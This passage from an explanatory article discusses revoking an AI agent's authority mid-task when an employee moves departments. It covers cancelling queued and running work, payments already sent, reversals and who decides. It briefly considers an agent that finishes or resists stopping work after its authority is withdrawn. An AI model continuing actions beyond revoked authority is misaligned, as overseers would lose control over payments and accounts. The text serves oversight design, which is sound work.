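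Proving that the verifier will eventually return "stopped" requires two further assumptions, that offline services come back and that work in progress eventually ends or expires. If a service never comes back, the result stays "unknown". The company can then cut that service off from its accounts or ask a person to investigate, but it shouldn't close the case just because a day has passed.

A company can get part of the benefit without the whole protocol. The harness can record every task, message and timer it creates, along with which service holds each one and whose authority the harness used. Someone can then at least work through that list when Dana moves.

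### Stopping or finishing

Halting everything at 11:22 can do more harm than letting some of it finish. Suppose the bank has just paid a supplier, but the agent hasn't yet marked the invoice as paid. If a barrier blocks that update, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the colleague who takes over may pay it again. It's safer to record the payment, but Dana's authority no longer covers this. The company needs either someone in finance to authorize it or a standing rule that lets the accounting system record payments already made.

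How easily a task can be stopped depends on how far it has got. Zhu and Wang point out that a proposed task can often simply be dropped, whereas an accepted one may already be in a queue, a running one may have given credentials to others, and one that is nearly done may finish before the cancellation takes effect. According to *CancelTask*, part of the documentation for the defence company Anduril's task-management software, a task is cancelled immediately if the system hasn't yet sent it to an agent. After that, the agent that received it decides whether it can stop, and must give a reason if it can't. Letting the agent decide makes sense for work that is dangerous to interrupt. It shouldn't have the last word on payments, though, because a company would then be relying on the agent it is trying to stop.

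The 06:00 batch is an easy case if no money has moved yet. The company should stop it, and a colleague can check the invoices and reschedule them. The suppliers may be paid a few hours late. A hold on funds needs more attention, since cancelling the batch may leave the money locked until somebody releases it.

Reversing a payment is a new action, which Dana's agent has also lost the right to take. Zhu and Wang leave it to a separate process with its own authorization. They compare it to sagas, a 1987 design for long database transactions in which the application undoes finished steps by running explicit compensating ones. A reversal isn't always desirable, either. The payment at 11:22:02 went out after Dana's transfer, but if the invoice was genuine, asking the supplier for the money back would only create more work. Somebody in finance should review the payment and either approve it after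 the fact or start a recovery.

The reason for the revocation may matter more than the stage of the work. When Dana changes departments, nobody doubts the invoices her agent has already matched, so completing a half-finished payment carries little risk. If her director withdraws approval for a supplier because its invoices look odd, the director wants to prevent that payment from finishing, even if stopping it leaves the accounts in a mess. A service can't infer the reason from a retired version number, so whoever revokes the permission should also specify whether work already under way may finish.
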